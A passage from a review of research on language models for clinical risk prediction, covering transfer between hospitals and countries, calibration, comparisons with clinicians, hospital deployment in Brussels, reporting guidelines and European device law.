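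A model trained on medical codes can perform almost as well in another country when both countries use the same codes. Delphi-2M, which forecasts many diseases at once, was trained on diagnoses coded in ICD-10, the international classification of diseases. *Deep sequence learning with multi-task supervision for scalable population health monitoring* gives an AUROC of about 0.69 for a generative model of this kind in UK Biobank and 0.67 in Danish registers, without retraining. In Diagnostics World News (2025), one of Delphi-2M's developers called the drop in performance on Danish data "very marginal".

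### One predictor in three countries

Kirchler, Ferro and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve transferability of electronic health record-based predictions*, also applied the trained predictor itself, GRASP, to data from other countries. They trained it on 391,921 people in UK Biobank and tested it on 253,991 people in FinnGen, a Finnish research collection, and 386,755 patients of the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York.

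GRASP uses a language model, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, only to convert the description of each diagnosis, drug or procedure into a list of numbers. It does this once for each description, and the results go into a lookup table. No patient data reach OpenAI. A separate neural network, trained on British outcomes, takes the numbers for all the entries in a person's record and predicts death and the onset of 21 diseases. If a Finnish code is missing from the British data, GRASP can still use it, because its description resembles descriptions in the training data.

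To measure what the descriptions contribute, the researchers trained the same network with random numbers in place of each entry's description. They also trained XGBoost, which uses boosted trees. In UK Biobank, all three models beat one that used only age and sex. The concordance index was higher by an average of 0.081 for GRASP, 0.078 for XGBoost and 0.069 for the network with random numbers, so the language model added almost nothing over XGBoost in that dataset.

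In Finland and New York, GRASP did better on average than both competitors. The gains were statistically significant for 12 of the 22 outcomes in Finland and 5 of the 22 in New York. This pattern would be expected if the descriptions help with unfamiliar coding and little else. The comparison is good evidence because all the models were trained on the same people and tested on the same new ones.

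Those tests used records that all three institutions had converted to a shared coding scheme. Conversion takes a hospital a lot of work, so the researchers also tested GRASP on Mount Sinai's diagnoses in their original American codes. GRASP's average gain over age and sex fell from 0.056 to 0.036, and performance got worse for 9 of the 22 outcomes. XGBoost couldn't transfer to the original codes because its columns stand for codes that the new data don't contain.

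GRASP's calibration was similar across the datasets, but only after the researchers recalibrated it using age, sex and the predicted risk. They list the need to recalibrate it for new populations as one of the method's limitations.

### A score from eight more cohorts

Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bio-Inspired Artificial Intelligence Multimorbidity Score for Human–Machine Clinical Risk Stratification*, studied people with at least two chronic conditions. They wrote each person's data as a short English report and gave it to DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, which they did not fine-tune. DeepSeek produced 17 values, such as a "biological age" for the heart and kidneys, a frailty age, and grades for diet and medical history. A Cox model, a regression for the time until an event, then used these values to predict death.

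The data came from 770,439 adults in UK Biobank and eight other long-running studies, including Chinese, Korean and Mexican ones. The concordance index in the eight external cohorts ranged from 0.67 to 0.86. Some of that spread is expected because one of the Chinese studies follows very old people, and age distinguishes their risks less well than it does in a mix of 40-year-olds and 80-year-olds.

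In every external cohort, the score beat five conventional indices of chronic disease, by 0.12 to 0.21. These margins are large, but the score and the indices used very different information. The reports DeepSeek read could include age, examination results, blood tests, habits and income, while a conventional index mainly adds up diagnoses or functional problems. The right comparison would be a Cox model with the same variables as the reports. Without it, it is unclear whether DeepSeek's 17 values are any better than the data in those reports.

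Calibration looks excellent, with ratios of observed to expected deaths close to 1.00 in the external cohorts. This is remarkable if the researchers applied the Cox model from UK Biobank unchanged in rural China, but the totals would match almost automatically if they refitted it or reset its baseline risk in each cohort. Liang and colleagues recalibrated the competing indices, so it would be natural for them to have adjusted their own score locally too. A ratio of 1.00 also doesn't measure the calibration slope.

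The same prompt template seems to have worked with survey answers from several countries once the researchers had translated the field names and converted the units. An untrained model can thus offer a single way to summarise records that differ in content and language, but the percentages still come from a trained regression.

### Extraction in Regensburg and Düsseldorf

The language model has an even smaller role in Bateni and Abdolali's appendicitis system. It reads a written account of a child with abdominal pain and fills in a form with fields such as temperature, white blood cell count and the diameter of the appendix on ultrasound. XGBoost, trained on real patient data, calculates the risk from the form. The language model then writes a summary for the doctor.

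A simple program between the two checks each value against a plausible range. It accepts white blood cell counts from 3 to 50 billion per litre and marks anything else as missing, which XGBoost can handle. This offers some protection when the system moves to a hospital that uses different units. For example, a count of 12,000 per microlitre, which equals 12 billion per litre, would be marked as missing instead of being read as 12,000 billion per litre. The check can't catch errors within the range, such as a protein level that is ten times too low but plausible for a healthy child.

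The data came from 782 children in Regensburg and 301 in Düsseldorf. In both the internal and external tests, the system had a higher F1 score and missed fewer cases of appendicitis than language models that made the diagnosis directly. The untrained models, when given the facts in their original order, were less accurate in Düsseldorf than a rule that diagnoses appendicitis in every child.

The test was easier than real use in two ways. The written accounts came from the tables, so they lacked the abbreviations and copied passages found in real notes. The form also has a field for length of stay, which isn't known when a child is still waiting for a diagnosis. Children who have an operation usually stay longer, so if XGBoost used this field, its results overstate how well it would predict in practice.

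The researchers also examined how reliable XGBoost's probabilities were, which should be done whenever a trained model is used at a new hospital. Appendicitis was much more common among the Düsseldorf children than among the Regensburg test patients (76% and 43%). Unless the recorded symptoms account for that difference, a model trained in Regensburg will give risks that are too low in Düsseldorf, even if a language model reads the notes and supplies its inputs.

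### Both kinds of model at the same second hospital

Few studies test a language model and a conventional model at the same new site, which is the comparison a hospital needs when choosing between two models developed elsewhere. GRASP comes close, but it uses its language model only to encode clinical codes. The appendicitis study concerns diagnosis rather than risk prediction. In the covid-19 study's external test, fine-tuned Mistral-7B had a lower F1 score than the best conventional model.

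Fadlon and colleagues provide the clearest comparison. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and trained XGBoost on data from hip-fracture patients at one hospital in Tel Aviv. Every six hours, each model estimated the chance of a later complication, defined as death, transfer to intensive care, another operation, readmission or a stay of more than 15 days. They then tested both models at a second hospital, Sheba, using the 30 variables the two hospitals had in common. For comparison, they also trained models on Sheba's own patients.

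| AUROC at Sheba | Trained in Tel Aviv | Trained at Sheba |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, latest values | 0.680 | 0.800 |
| Llama-3-8B, latest values | 0.709 | 0.799 |
| Llama-3-8B, several past values of each test | 0.730 | 0.810 |
| Llama-3-8B, recent events in order | 0.747 | 0.809 |

With its best input format, the imported Llama model beat the imported XGBoost by 0.067. More than half of that lead came from the input, because XGBoost received only the latest value of each variable while Llama also received earlier measurements. When both models received the same information, the lead was 0.029. They had performed about equally on that input in Tel Aviv (0.758 for Llama and 0.760 for XGBoost), so the language model seems to have transferred better.

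It is unclear how precise the 0.029 is. The test's 36,072 predictions came from only 1,388 admissions, and predictions made six hours apart for the same patient are hardly independent. The published cross-hospital results have no confidence intervals. They also omit logistic regression, which was only 0.007 behind XGBoost in Tel Aviv and might have transferred better.

The researchers argue that language models are more flexible because they can also use variables that only one hospital records, but using them did not help in this test. With all 40 of Sheba's variables, the best format had an AUROC of 0.744, slightly below the 0.747 with the 30 shared ones.

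The right-hand column of the table matters more for a hospital that has its own labels. XGBoost trained at Sheba reached an AUROC of 0.800, about 0.05 higher than the best imported language model and 0.12 higher than imported XGBoost. But Sheba had more than 11,000 admissions for training, which many hospitals don't have for a single kind of fracture.

A larger study reports a smaller drop in performance at outside institutions. In *Integrating large language models for enhanced predictive analytics in healthcare*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model with 7 billion weights on data from 42,160 patients who had had a scan. The model itself predicts outcomes including death within 90 days, admission to intensive care and readmission. Its average AUROC was 0.84, and results at three outside institutions differed only modestly from the internal results.

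It also outperformed logistic regression, random forests and other conventional models, including in the external tests. However, conventional models did slightly better when the input was only demographic data, and the language model moved ahead as the researchers added laboratory values, diagnoses and the written scan reports. Language models are especially good at reading reports, so this isn't a clean comparison on structured data. The study also gives an accuracy of 0.73 for sorting patients into periods of risk, which is a measure of classification rather than calibration.

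Local fine-tuning can recover some of the performance a model loses at a new hospital. NYU Langone's *Creating Foundational AI Models for the Health System* describes this for NYUTron, which predicts from doctors' notes rather than tables. The group's hospitals in Manhattan and Brooklyn have different patients. NYUTron performed worse in Brooklyn, and further training there made up for the drop. This fine-tuning again requires labelled data from patients at the new hospital.

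No comparable test exists for calibration. Fadlon and colleagues took the token probabilities of two answer words and could have compared them with outcomes at Sheba, but they report only AUROCs. It is therefore unclear whether their fine-tuned model kept its calibration better or worse than XGBoost did. The model's ability to read variable names would not have given it the complication rate at Sheba, so a hospital importing such a model should expect to recalibrate it, as it would with the stroke and liver models.

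## Comparisons with clinicians and use in hospitals

Hospital doctors already estimate their patients' risks. A retrospective benchmark can show that a conventional model ranks patients better than a language model, but not whether either model improves on the doctors' estimates or whether anyone would use it.

In a prospective cohort, researchers enrol patients before anyone knows the outcome and decide in advance what to record and when. This makes it much harder for late information, such as a dying patient's last blood pressure, to get into the inputs. In a comparison with clinicians, doctors and the model judge the same patients. Observing a deployed system shows what staff choose to use it for. But to find out whether patients benefit, researchers need a trial in which some doctors see the predictions and others don't.

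### Knee osteoarthritis and a rule that predicts no change

Li (2026), in *Performance of a Large Language Model for Predicting Clinical and Radiographic Outcomes*, followed 111 patients with knee osteoarthritis at one hospital for six months. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and a rheumatologist received the same interview records and imaging reports, so the study didn't test predictions from structured clinical data. Both scored each patient's symptoms on WOMAC, a questionnaire about pain, stiffness and function, and graded the damage to the joint. They then predicted what the score and grade would be after six months. A senior physician determined the actual outcomes.

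DeepSeek assessed the patients' current state well, and its diagnosis agreed with the physician's in 105 of 111 cases. Its forecasts of the six-month symptom score were worse, with an average error between 5.92 and 6.58 points across three runs, compared with 3.86 for the rheumatologist. They were no more accurate than assuming that every patient's score would stay the same, which gave an average error of 5.43.

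Comparing a model with a simple baseline takes little effort, but many studies don't do it. A 2025 review, *Applications of generative artificial intelligence in outcome prediction in intensive care medicine*, reports that GPT-4 Turbo predicted the length of intensive care stays from medical notes with an average error of 1.1 days, the same as a baseline that ignored the notes.

The rheumatologist also predicted the grade of joint damage correctly for 96 patients, compared with 74 to 76 for DeepSeek. Some of this lead may come from the rheumatologist and the grader, both physicians, reading imaging reports in similar ways. Joint damage usually progresses slowly, so the result depends heavily on how the grader reads those reports. The study also tested only one rheumatologist, and another might have done better or worse.

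Li reports that DeepSeek's answers were unstable, although the agreement between runs looks excellent by one measure. The intraclass correlation coefficients were 0.982 and 0.965, where 1 is perfect. Yet all the runs gave exactly the same answer for only 31.5% of patients in one case and 6.3% in the other. The two measures are compatible because the coefficient compares the variation between runs with the variation between patients:

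ICC = variance between patients / (variance between patients + variance between runs)

If the patients' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, coefficients of 0.982 and 0.965 correspond to standard deviations between runs of about 2.0 and 2.9 points. Differences of that size hardly affect how patients rank, but they are not trivial for an individual patient when the rheumatologist's average error is 3.86 points. The 6.3% exact agreement makes the model look more erratic than it is, because on a scale with many points even small differences count as disagreement.

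### GPT-4 and the risk of intubation

Two early studies using GPT-4 had more favourable results. In *ChatGPT achieves comparable accuracy to specialist physicians in predicting the efficacy*, Liu, Duan and colleagues (2023) studied 71 adults receiving high-flow nasal oxygen at two Chinese hospitals. If this treatment fails, doctors intubate the patient and connect a ventilator, and doing so late can increase the risk of death. Fourteen patients needed intubation within 48 hours.

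The researchers wrote each patient's baseline data and measurements after six hours as a short text. GPT-4 and the doctors rated the risk of intubation from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 6 (extremely likely). GPT-4 had an AUROC of 0.821 (95% confidence interval 0.698 to 0.943), compared with 0.782 (0.619 to 0.945) for specialists in respiratory and critical care and 0.662 (0.518 to 0.805) for other physicians.

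Only 14 of the 71 patients needed intubation, so the comparison with specialists is very imprecise. At a cut-off of 4, chosen on the same 71 patients, GPT-4 flagged 11 of the 14 who needed intubation and 14 of the 57 who didn't. The specialists flagged 10 in each group, so GPT-4 found one more case but raised four more false alarms. These counts are calculated from the published percentages, after correcting for what appears to be a swap of sensitivity and specificity in the paper.

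The design also put the doctors at a disadvantage. Each group had three physicians who rated about 24 patients each, while GPT-4 rated all 71. If one doctor's 4 meant the same as another's 3, combining their ratings would lower the group's AUROC even if each doctor ranked their own patients well. The doctors also judged a written summary, whereas at the bedside they could have seen how hard a patient was working to breathe. The study therefore compares GPT-4 with doctors who read the same text, not with normal practice. It also cannot assess calibration, because the ratings were not probabilities.

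### GPT-4 and survival after cardiac arrest

Amacher, Arpagaus and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction of outcomes after cardiac arrest by a generative artificial intelligence model*, ran a much larger test on structured data from 713 patients who had been resuscitated after a cardiac arrest and admitted to intensive care in Basel between 2012 and 2022. GPT-4 received 16 variables, including age, the time until resuscitation began, lactate and pupil reaction, and gave a probability of survival. The researchers prompted it three times for each patient and averaged the estimates.

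GPT-4 predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.82, 0.83 and 0.84 for three established clinical scores on the same patients. With a sample of this size, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4 is roughly 0.82 to 0.88, so none of the four was clearly best. Other research groups had developed the scores on their own patients. The study did not compare GPT-4 with doctors or with a conventional model trained in Basel.

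The average predicted mortality was 44%, and 43% of patients died. These figures are much closer than in the studies of rare outcomes, but that would be expected if untrained models default to middling risks, because the actual death rate was also middling. The study doesn't report a calibration slope, so the individual risks may still have been too extreme.

GPT-4 also gave a yes-or-no prediction of whether each patient would survive. It predicted death for 229 patients, 35 of whom left the hospital alive. These errors support Amacher and colleagues' warning against basing a decision to withdraw life support on any single test or score.

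The study had two further problems:

- In 8% to 14% of cases per run, GPT-4 gave illogical answers, such as a higher chance of surviving with good brain function than of surviving at all. It corrected them when the researchers asked it to reconsider. The corrections hardly affected the AUROC for death, but they raised the AUROC for poor neurological outcome from 0.75 to 0.84. A simple program could detect such contradictions, but a doctor who asked only one of the two questions would never notice.
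- The researchers filled in missing values with a statistical method that used the patients' outcomes. If those values went into the prompts, they gave GPT-4 indirect information about who died. The clinical scores could have benefited in the same way.

Both GPT-4 studies collected patient data prospectively, but neither gave predictions to the treating doctors. The models are also several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

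### Predictions that change the outcome

Like intubation, death after cardiac arrest often depends on a doctor's decision. Most patients who die after reaching intensive care die after doctors withdraw life support because they expect severe brain damage. Amacher and colleagues point out that these doctors had access to the same 16 variables as GPT-4. If doctors stop treating patients with unreactive pupils, a model that predicts death from unreactive pupils will be right even about patients who might have recovered with continued treatment. Its AUROC then partly measures agreement with the doctors. The same problem affects the clinical scores and much of the medical literature GPT-4 learned from.

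The problem gets worse once doctors see the predictions. *Beware the self-fulfilling prophecy* (Liu and Duan, 2024), by two of the researchers from the intubation study, describes a hypothetical patient with a predicted 70% risk of needing intubation. The doctors intubate at once to avoid a dangerous delay, and the prediction then appears to have been correct.

Recalibration can go wrong when doctors' decisions affect the recorded outcome. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 70% risk of needing intubation, but only 40 of them would need it. If doctors intubate all 100, the recorded rate is 100%, and 70% looks too low. Recalibrating on these data would raise the predicted risks further, although they were already too high. An accurate prediction can also look like an overestimate if it leads to treatment that prevents a death.

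Liu and Duan propose that specialists review decisions made with AI and publish the corrected data. This would catch some bad decisions, but reviewers can't observe what would have happened without the tube. A hospital could instead start by recording the model's predictions without showing them to the treating doctors, to check calibration under existing practice. It could then show doctors the predictions for a random half of patients and compare outcomes between the two halves.

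No published trial appears to have done this with a general-purpose language model's risk estimates from structured data. Prospective work is scarce in neighbouring areas too. *Applications of DeepSeek in Medicine*, a scoping review from June 2026, found 176 articles on decision support and treatment planning, nine of them prospective, including two randomised trials. Most of the 41 papers covered by *Large Language Models in Critical Care Medicine* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) were retrospective. An intermediate design uses past cases to test whether a model improves doctors' decisions, though it cannot show whether patients' outcomes would improve. *Evaluation of DeepSeek with a RAG-based knowledge base in preoperative assessment* (Wu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) used this design with junior physicians and the records of 292 joint replacement patients.

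### What staff at a Brussels hospital asked for

Hospitals use language models mostly for purposes other than risk prediction. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant at Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc in Brussels. It runs the open-weight model Qwen3-235B on the hospital's own server, so patient data stay inside the hospital. Doctors open it from a patient's record, and it receives structured fields, such as age, chronic conditions and medications, along with up to 20 clinical documents.

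During a one-month pilot, 28 senior physicians started 482 conversations:

| Purpose of the first message | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Summarising the record | 29.5% |
| Finding specific information | 29.2% |
| Suggesting possible diagnoses | 25.1% |
| Writing notes | 15.1% |

Predicting a patient's risk is not among these categories. The language model sorted the conversations itself, using only the first message and an automatically generated title, so it would have missed requests for a prognosis made later in a conversation. After the pilot, the hospital opened the assistant to all its physicians, nurses and students. Between May and October 2025, 1,028 people used it in 14,910 conversations, still mainly to find information and get help with documentation.

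The geriatricians came closest to risk prediction when they used the assistant to collect the inputs for HEMORR2HAGES, a conventional score for bleeding risk. The assistant found the right data but misinterpreted some of the score's components, for example by not recognising that one refers to active bleeding. One physician commented that it had correctly concluded that the patient needed blood thinners and close monitoring, although the details of the score were wrong. A doctor who read only the conclusion would therefore have had no reason to doubt the score.

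The study doesn't show how often such errors occurred. Users rated only 47 of the 815 answers in the pilot, 25 positively and 22 negatively. Griot and colleagues chose to measure adoption rather than clinical outcomes or time saved. Frequent use shows that staff found the assistant convenient, but not whether its answers were correct.

### Reporting guidelines and device law

Reporting guidelines specify what researchers should disclose but don't set a minimum standard of performance. Under TRIPOD+AI, the 2024 guideline for clinical prediction models, researchers should specify how they evaluated a model, for example by its discrimination, calibration and clinical utility. Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025) extended it to language models in *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*. The extension has 19 main items and covers studies that develop, tune,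 prompt or evaluate a language model. Under the first item, a study's title should identify the task, the target population and the outcome.

*Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, a 2026 study of radiology research, explains that the extension was needed because a language model can give different answers to the same input. Its provider can also replace it without notice. Under the REFINE checklist, studies should therefore report the model's developer, exact version or programming identifier, release date and training cut-off, as well as a name such as "GPT-5".

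A published threshold or correction may no longer apply if the model or prompt changes. In Kuo and colleagues' study of brain haemorrhage, the best threshold changed with the prompt, and a new model version could also change it. Researchers often omit details of the model and the prompts. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology*, a 2025 review, applied TRIPOD-LLM to studies of kidney disease and found that many left out this information.

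Medical device law also applies to the tool. The Brussels hospital notified the Belgian medicines agency of its assistant as an in-house device under Article 5(5) of the European Medical Device Regulation. This exemption lets a hospital make and use a device for its own patients, subject to requirements for safety, performance and quality management. The hospital can't transfer the device to another legal entity, such as a second hospital that wants the same tool.

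Griot and colleagues place the assistant in class IIa, a medium-risk category. Software moves into a higher class if the decisions it informs could cause serious harm or death. A tool that predicts death after cardiac arrest could therefore face stricter requirements than one that summarises records. The regulation requires evidence of performance but doesn't specify how closely predicted risks must match outcomes.

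The hospital also followed the European Union's AI Act, which imposes duties such as technical documentation and monitoring after deployment for high-risk systems. It records which model version produced each answer. Before an update, staff test the new model on medical exam questions and internal tasks, and selected physicians then try it. These checks are sensible for an assistant that finds information, but they would not be enough for a risk score, because a new version could answer exam questions better and still double every patient's predicted risk. Before switching, the hospital would also need to run the new version on past patients with known outcomes and refit any correction applied to its predictions.

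### Letting a conventional model calculate the risk

A hospital can avoid many of these problems by having a conventional model calculate the risk and a language model explain it, as in Bateni and Abdolali's appendicitis system. The risk estimate then doesn't depend on the prompt's wording, and the hospital can recalibrate it in the usual way. The explanation may still convey the estimate incorrectly.

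In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) simulated predictions with risks from 5% to 95% and gave nine language models 100 sampled values for each prediction. The models had to choose one of seven phrases for the risk, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the prediction was. The prompts covered six situations, including cancer, floods and restaurant recommendations.

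Most models usually chose the same phrase when given the same prediction again, but often it was a poor choice. The study's calibration score, which runs from 0 to 1, measures whether a model uses stronger phrases for higher numbers, and is reduced if the model never uses some phrases. It does not compare predicted risks with outcomes. For the risk phrases, GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 and the next best model, Qwen3-32B, scored 0.78. GPT-5.4 also used the phrases much as experts do, with an average error of 8 percentage points, while other models were off by 24 to 41 points and tended to overstate the risk.

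The general conclusion that calibration is poor therefore applies mainly to the weaker models, six of which have at most 8 billion parameters. GPT-5.4 described the risks well.

All nine models did badly at describing uncertainty. GPT-5.4 scored 0.37, and none scored above 0.40. They mostly chose moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain", even when the prompt stated the amount of uncertainty directly. But the test may be too strict. For a risk near 45%, the most uncertain simulated prediction ranged from about 32% to 59% and the most certain from about 42% to 48%. Even the wider range doesn't justify the phrase "completely uncertain", yet a model loses points for never using it. When the researchers measured uncertainty by the spread of the values instead, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57.

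No doctors or patients read the phrases, so the study can't show whether they would lead to better decisions. Even well-chosen phrases are too coarse for many treatment rules. Patients with risks of 12% and 25% might both be described as "unlikely" to have a heart attack, although only the second exceeds a 20% treatment threshold. Ordinary software can insert the calculated percentage into the text, so that the language model writes only the words around it. Someone still has to check those words, because the Brussels assistant reached the right conclusion but explained a bleeding score wrongly.
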